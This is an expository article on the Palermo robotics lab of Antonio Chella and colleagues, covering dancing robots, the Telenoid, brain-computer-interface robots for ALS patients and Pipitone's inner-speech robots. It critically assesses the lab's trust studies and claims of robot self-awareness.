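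In an invented example, the robot has seen someone put a red disc to the right of a blue square and, in a second demonstration, a green triangle in front of a blue disc. Now it has a green disc and a blue square, arranged as in the first demonstration. Suppose each matching shape earns 3 points, each matching colour 2 and a matching arrangement 1. The first demonstration scores 9 (two shapes, one colour and the arrangement) and the second scores 4 (two colours), so the robot puts the disc to the right of the square.

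The published example is similarly simple. After two demonstrations, the robot matched a new scene to the first of them, grasped the object and moved it to the right place. Chella and colleagues gave no success rate over repeated trials. They described the process as inferring the user's intention. This description is generous, because the scoring cannot distinguish between a person who moves a disc next to a square to put the two together and one who only wants to clear the space where the disc was.

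The robot in ConSCIS can simulate an action in conceptual space before carrying it out. The paper mentions this in only one sentence, but it is the most interesting feature for the dispute over machine consciousness. Cicerobot did the same, and the group presented it as part of that robot's consciousness, whereas in ConSCIS it is simply a step in planning. So the group could build a robot that tried out its actions in advance, and explain how it worked, without referring to consciousness. This supports the sceptics' case about the planner, but it has no bearing on the later robots, which, unlike the one in ConSCIS, represented themselves.

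### A dancing robot

Infantino and his ICAR colleagues Augello, Pilato, Vella and Adriano Manfrè did most of the group's work on creative robots. Their best-known project was ROBODANZA, in which a small NAO humanoid danced with professional dancers and followed the rhythm they clapped or tapped on a table. Chella is credited in Infantino, Augello and colleagues' *ROBODANZA* and co-authored *Creation and cognition for humanoid live dancing* (2016).

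Manfré, Augello and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Interactive Genetic Algorithms for Creative Humanoid Dancing*, gave the method in detail. The software divides the music at its beats and assigns each fragment to one of nine loudness classes. For each fragment it chooses one of 20 basic movements, using two tables of probabilities. Table T, which a choreographer designs, gives the chance that one movement follows another. Table E links movements to loudness. For music with loudness classes s₁, s₂ and so on, the software looks for the sequence of movements m₁, m₂ and so on that makes this product, taken over all the beats, as large as possible:

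∏ T(mₜ₋₁, mₜ) · E(mₜ, sₜ)

Suppose the robot has just raised an arm, and T gives a wave a probability of 0.6 and a bow 0.4. The next fragment is loud, and E gives the wave 0.1 and the bow 0.3 for a loud fragment. Multiplying the two values gives 0.06 for the wave and 0.12 for the bow, so the bow is the better choice at this step, although the software chooses by comparing complete sequences. If a combination of movements makes the robot fall over, the software lowers that combination's probability in T.

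The robot learns table E by a kind of artificial evolution. The software starts with 1,000 random tables, scores the dances they produce and breeds the next generation from 100 of them. In each generation it also shows a human teacher five simulated dances, chosen at random regardless of score, and protects the tables that produced the ones the teacher likes. The repertoire is complete when 100 tables are protected, which takes at least 20 generations.

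Manfré and colleagues tried four ways of scoring the robot's dance, using 73 beats of music assembled from six pieces. Three compared the dance with a professional dancer's sequence of 73 movements, and the fourth compared it only with the music. All four reached their best values after about 15 generations. Scoring by exact agreement with the professional produced imitation. The music-only score produced a distinct style, which the researchers thought might be more creative.

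That last result depends partly on how the choreographer numbered the movements. The music-only score compares the loudness class, from 1 to 9, with the movement's number, from 1 to 20. Similar movements have neighbouring numbers, but a higher number doesn't mean a "louder" movement. The results also show only that the search settles down, not that people enjoy the dance. In *An automatic system for humanoid dance creation* (2016), Manfrè, Infantino and colleagues had asked three professional judges to rate an earlier version, and described the ratings as very satisfying.

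Augello and others at ICAR then replaced the fixed movements with learned ones. In *Creative Robot Dance with Variational Encoder* (2017), they recorded four people dancing, two of whom had little experience, and trained a neural network to produce new poses from the loudness of the music and its variation.

These papers also use psychological terms for simple mechanisms. The dancing robot has an "affiliation" need, which it satisfies by detecting a human face. Infantino went further in later papers, which the University of Palermo's *Ignazio Infantino* lists. In a 2017 paper, a NAO has sensors for "pain" in its joints and "pleasure" when someone strokes its head, and a 2020 paper describes a robot with such sensors as aware of its body. The habit of describing robots in mental terms therefore extended beyond Chella's side of the group.

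### Osaka and the hospital

Sorbello's main contribution was a collaboration with Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, who is known for androids that closely resemble people. Ishiguro's Telenoid, a remotely operated robot, is much plainer, with a simplified face and short stumps for limbs. Giuseppe Balistreri linked the two groups directly. He thanked Chella, Ishiguro and Sorbello in his doctoral thesis on androids (Balistreri, 2012), and he listed affiliations in both Palermo and Japan in *Exploring the Natural Reaction of Young and Aged Person with Telenoid*.

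In *Telenoid android robot as an embodied perceptual social regulation medium* (2014), Sorbello, Chella and colleagues found that people perceived the Telenoid as an autonomous, cooperative agent. Since the Telenoid is designed for a human operator, this is more evidence of how people respond to a humanlike body than of any autonomy in the machine. A Palermo thesis by Giardina describes tests with older people, autistic children and patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Ishiguro's laboratory and Palermo's university hospital took part.

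Chella also worked on robots that ALS patients could control with their brain signals. In *Reaching and Grasping a Glass of Water by Locked-In ALS Patients* (2017), patients directed a NAO robot through a brain-computer interface, which translates the brain's electrical activity into commands. Such a system could help people who depend on carers for every daily need.

*A Human-Humanoid Interaction Through the Use of BCI for Locked-In ALS Patients* (2018) studied four ALS patients who were almost completely paralysed but could still move their eyes normally, and four healthy people of similar age, education and computer experience. The system combined measures of the user's attention, intention and focus into one number, the biofeedback factor, and used it to trigger robot behaviours suited to that user. The paper deals only with the user's mental states and treats the robot as a tool. Four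 patients are too few to show how well the method would work for others, especially those who have lost control of their eyes.

### Football, Bach and teamwork

Much of the rest of Chella's work is also ordinary robotics. The university's database, *Antonio Chella*, lists 254 works under his name, though the total may be unreliable because one is a lung cancer drug trial. The list includes methods for finding a route among moving obstacles and simulations of the small humanoids that his team "Artisti" used in the 2006 RoboCup football competition. More recent papers apply quantum computing to robot swarms. A 2018 paper describes a neural network that learned from Bach chorales and correctly continued three interrupted melodies.

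Seidita's work with Chella and Francesco Lanza comes closer to the lab's ideas about self-consciousness. In a paper for the 2018 Palermo workshop, which the US Air Force's research office funded, the three proposed an architecture for teams of people and robots. The robot represents its own abilities and goals as well as its human partner's, and anticipates the result of an action before choosing it. If it determines that it cannot do part of a job, it can hand that part to the person. The researchers presented this as a requirement for teamwork and did not say that it would make the robot conscious. They wrote that ongoing experiments in their laboratory were confirming that the design could be built as a set of software agents, but the paper did not include those experiments, and they left the complete system for later.

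## Arianna Pipitone and robots that talk to themselves

The US Air Force project that supported Seidita's work on teams also led the lab to inner speech, or silently talking to oneself. Chella's *Self-Consciousness and Theory of Mind for a Robot Developing Trust Relationships* (2019), the project's final report, is mostly about a robot that links each action to what the robot must know about itself to perform that action, so that it can explain a failure. Inner speech appears only in the last of six chapters, as "a new concept" with preliminary results. A second Air Force award supported the later experiments on trust.

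### From chatbots to robots

Arianna Pipitone, who built most of the inner speech system, worked on language technology before robots. Her bibliography, *Arianna Pipitone*, begins in 2009 with work on TutorJ, a tutoring program, and continues with question answering in Italian and software for matching databases to formal maps of concepts. Her main co-author in those years was Roberto Pirrone, and the two also built an Italian-language chatbot. She began publishing with Chella in 2018.

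Pipitone now works in the university's Department of Humanities, according to the University of Palermo's *PIPITONE, Arianna*, which does not give her rank. Her 2021 papers with Chella listed her in engineering. ICAR's undated staff page, *Arianna Pipitone*, also lists her as a research fellow in the Cognitive Systems for Robotics group.

Chella's 2019 report relied on the psychological theory of Alain Morin, of Mount Royal University in Calgary, that inner speech and self-awareness are closely linked. A year later, Morin co-authored *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020). He and Chella conceived the study, Pipitone proposed the architecture and ran the robot experiments, and Morin and his colleague Famira Racy contributed the psychology.

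One of Morin's arguments is that self-talk gives people distance from their feelings. A person who is simply sad is too immersed in the feeling to observe it, but saying "I feel sad" adds a description through which the person can examine it. The evidence includes correlations between questionnaire measures of self-talk and self-awareness, and a case in which someone lost both after a brain injury. This is a reason to try inner speech in a robot, but there is little reason to expect the same result, because all the evidence comes from people, who already have feelings to describe.

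### The inner ear

The design's central loop comes from the psychologist Alan Baddeley's model of working memory. In people, a short-term store holds the sound of words for a second or two, and a rehearsal process repeats them to retain them. In the robot, the store acts as an inner ear and the rehearsal process as an inner voice. A "central executive" retrieves information from long-term memory and selects what the inner voice produces next.

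Suppose the robot is looking at a table with fruit and cutlery on it. Its vision software produces the labels "apple", "round" and "green", and the inner ear receives the first label as if someone had said it aloud. The central executive searches a network of stored facts and forms the phrase "apple is a fruit". The robot then hears this phrase, either silently or through its own loudspeaker and microphone. In response, it retrieves another fruit, produces "orange is a fruit" and looks for an orange. When it finds one, "orange" enters the loop as a new label. Fruit and cutlery often occurred together in training, so the next word is "knife".

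Both kinds of expectation, from stored knowledge and from past association, come from the 1997 vision system. The new system turns each intermediate result into a phrase, which comes back to the robot in the same way as another person's words. Chella and colleagues left connecting this loop to the lab's more capable vision systems for later.

Chella cited some evidence that such a loop can help a machine. In a simulation by Rob Clowes, one of the chairs of the Hatfield symposium, an agent's outputs were words such as "left" and "grab". When the simulation fed these words back to the agent as inputs, it mastered its task in far fewer generations than without the feedback.

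### Laying the table

Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *What robots want?*, put the loop into a Pepper robot that helped a person lay a table. They built it with ACT-R, a standard framework for modelling human thought as a set of if-then rules. The robot knew where each item belonged, and sponges glued to the plastic cutlery made it easier to grip. When the person asked for the napkin on the fork, which breaks the rules of etiquette, the process went like this:

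1. Speech recognition picks out "place", "napkin", "on" and "fork". The robot retrieves their meanings from memory and combines them into a command.
2. The robot says to itself that it has to place the napkin on the fork, and then asks itself what the etiquette requires.
3. Memory supplies the answer that the napkin belongs on the plate, and the robot says aloud that the request breaks the rule.
4. It hears this sentence, which triggers a rule for dilemmas. The rule retrieves a question for the person: "Sorry, do you desire that?"
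5. The person says yes. Another rule raises the value of the requested action, and the robot goes ahead.

The experiment had one participant and 60 trials, 30 with inner speech and 30 without. In each set, 20 trials contained a conflict: a request that broke the etiquette, a request for something already on the table, or a fault in the robot.

| | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
|---|---|---|
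| Successful trials | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials the participant found transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Average time from request to action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

A trial was "transparent" if the participant believed that the robot's decision could be traced and reproduced. Pipitone and Chella noted that this measure clearly favors a robot that explains itself. They also argued that the extra time was not wasted, because the person was listening or answering questions, though nearly a minute is a long wait for a napkin.

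The success rates are harder to interpret. A trial counted as successful if the robot started the right routine without breaking a rule, whether or not it then gripped the object. Yet with inner speech, the napkin trial counted as a success although the robot set out to put the napkin on the fork. Without inner speech, the trial counted as a failure even if the robot did the same. The difference is that the robot with inner speech had asked the person first. Asking is better behaviour, but a programmer could add that question to a robot that never talks to itself.

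The experiment therefore compared a robot that reasons aloud and asks for help with one that mostly gives up when it meets a conflict. It did not include a third robot that runs the same rules silently and asks the same questions, so it shows that the rules, questions and spoken reasoning together improved the robot's behaviour, but not that hearing its own words did. Pipitone and Chella acknowledged other limits: the designer had fixed all the robot's knowledge, it learned nothing from its reasoning, and it could interpret only commands made of a verb, an object and a place.

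### In front of a mirror

Later in 2021, Pipitone and Chella published *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*. In the mirror test, an animal or a child has to recognise its own reflection. Robots had usually attempted it by matching the movements they saw with the movements they were making. Pipitone and Chella's robot instead turned its signals into symbols and reasoned about them in a dialogue with itself until it concluded whether it was the robot in the mirror.

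This is a different and perhaps more flexible way of solving the problem, since a robot could in principle combine several clues in a chain of reasoning. An article on the Conscious Robots website, *Can a robot pass the mirror test?*, had already pointed out that the test is one of self-recognition, not a general test for consciousness. Unlike a chimpanzee, a robot also has designers who know about the test beforehand and can give it the concepts it needs to pass.

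### The trust study and its fixed script

If people can hear how a robot reaches its decisions, they may trust it more. To test this, the lab worked with the Palermo psychologists Alessandro Geraci and Antonella D'Amico. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021) reported preliminary results from 27 volunteers. Each spent about 15 minutes working with Pepper to lay a virtual table on a tablet, and filled in questionnaires before and after.

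Average trust rose from 65.7 to 68.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. The volunteers rated the robot as more humanlike, more alive and more intelligent, but no safer. The researchers also reported a significant rise in likeability, but their test statistic (1.40 with 26 degrees of freedom) is too small to support that. The pandemic had prevented them from recruiting a control group, and they said the changes might have come simply from meeting the robot.

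That explanation was the more likely one for trust. Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, compared 33 people who heard the inner speech with 18 who did not. None of the participants had met a robot in person before. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a gap at least this large between the two groups' changes if inner speech had no effect.

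| Rating | With inner speech, before and after | Without inner speech, before and after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 65.6 → 74.5 | 67.8 → 76.4 | 0.94 |
| Humanlike (1–5) | 2.67 → 3.28 | 2.78 → 2.98 | 0.11 |
| Alive (1–5) | 3.20 → 3.76 | 3.46 → 3.51 | 0.02 |
| Likeable (1–5) | 4.07 → 4.29 | 4.03 → 4.10 | 0.43 |
| Intelligent (1–5) | 3.89 → 4.18 | 4.16 → 4.02 | 0.04 |
| Safe (1–5) | 3.91 → 3.97 | 3.98 → 3.98 | 0.81 |

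Trust rose by almost the same amount in both groups. The researchers suggested that the novelty of meeting Pepper had hidden any smaller effect, and that laying a table involves too little risk to test trust properly. Inner speech seemed to make the robot appear more alive and more intelligent, but the evidence for even these two effects is weak. With six ratings tested, one or two p-values may fall below 0.05 by chance, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The control group was also small because many people had dropped out of it, and it had started with higher scores on both ratings.

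The robot in this study did not use the full reasoning loop. The researchers wrote the dialogue in advance so that everyone heard the same things. Each event on the tablet had a number that called up a sentence, and that sentence called up the next one. If a participant insisted on having the knife on the wrong side of the plate, the robot said to itself, "I don't want to disappoint him", and then agreed. It delivered its self-talk in an altered voice, without gestures and with rainbow-coloured lights, so that people could tell it from remarks addressed to them.

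The fixed script is good experimental practice, and it lets the study show how people react to a robot that seems to think aloud. But the robot's inner lines were also chattier and more personal than its other lines, and sometimes sarcastic, so the study cannot separate the effect of thinking aloud from the effect of personality. The study also provides no evidence about the robot's self-awareness, because the line about disappointing someone came from a list, and a recording of the same sentences, played at the right moments, should have impressed the participants just as much.

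### Claims of self-awareness

The lab's claims about the loop have varied in strength. In his 2019 report, Chella wrote that "a conscious thought emerges" from a single round between the inner voice and the inner ear. In the 2020 paper, Chella and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the robot has "a simple form of self-awareness", but they still expected the architecture's components to "replicate self-awareness via inner speech in robots". In *What robots want?*, Pipitone and Chella called their framework "an essential step toward a robot model of self-consciousness".

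The claim of a simple form of self-awareness rests on one example. When the robot watches a person take an apple, it produces "arm is moving" and then "grasp apple". When it takes the apple itself, it produces "my arm is moving" and "I grasp apple". It adds "my" because both the camera and the motor sensors in its arm register the movement. This puts the higher-order perception from the 2008 architecture into words. Unlike anything in the trust study's script, the word "my" carries real information, because it distinguishes the robot's own arm from someone else's.

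An argument that Chella himself published with Manzotti in 2018 gives reason to doubt whether this should be called self-awareness. They argued that a description of what a system does is the same whether or not the system is conscious, so it cannot explain consciousness. The inner speech loop is such a description. Manzotti and Chella also noted that nobody expects Siri or Google Assistant, which also talk, to have any experience, and that no one had claimed "anything close to a feeling" in a machine. The 2008 review's complaint about loaded terms also applies to "inner speech".

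The 2020 paper partly answers the objection about feelings, although Chella and his colleagues did not present it as an answer. They distinguish awareness as experience from awareness as self-monitoring, and say they are trying to build the second. The objection does not apply to self-monitoring, because a robot can keep track of its own arm without feeling anything. This makes their claim much easier to defend but also much more modest, since a printer that reports a paper jam also monitors itself. They accepted that full self-awareness would take a good deal more, including comparing oneself with others, imagining oneself from outside, thinking about one's future and understanding other minds.

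### The lab in 2025 and 2026

Large language models have since removed one limit of the 2021 robot, its small stock of sentence patterns. *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance* (2025), which Chella co-authored, describes a robot that helps people follow a diet. It combines language models with logical rules and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), and uses inner speech to plan its actions. In a small test, people who saw only the inner speech could tell what the user had asked for and what the robot was going to do. The robot still answers more slowly than a person, though its designers considered the delay acceptable for single questions. They left the 2021 question of how inner speech affects trust for a future study.

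Other recent work returns to older interests. A bibliography of Chella's papers lists a 2025 article on robots that selectively replay visual memories and evaluate themselves. It builds on the global workspace theory, which Manzotti and Chella had criticised in 2018. Chella evidently still finds the theory useful for designing robots, whether or not it explains experience. Another 2025 article describes lifelike avatars that imitate a particular person's conversational style, which fits the influencer's avatar on the department's list of projects. Such an avatar very probably uses a language model, but replaying visual memories may not require one.

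The robot orchestra conductor also has a forerunner in a 2017 paper, which describes a humanoid robot using gestures to convey the audience's emotions to an orchestra during a live performance. The University of Palermo describes the conductor as an experiment in new forms of art and does not mention a language model. The lab uses its two Pepper robots and its NAO for this work.

Pipitone's research on inner speech has moved towards emotion. The University of Palermo's *CORVAIA, Sophia* lists a March 2025 article by Corvaia, Pipitone and Chella that models a robot's emotions using inner speech and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory, and another work, from June 2026, on inner speech and theories of emotion. Pipitone has also written with Chella and John Sullins on inner dialogue as a basis for moral reasoning in robots. In 2025 she returned to her first subject in a chapter on chatbots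 and voice assistants, written with Chella and ICAR's Agnese Augello.
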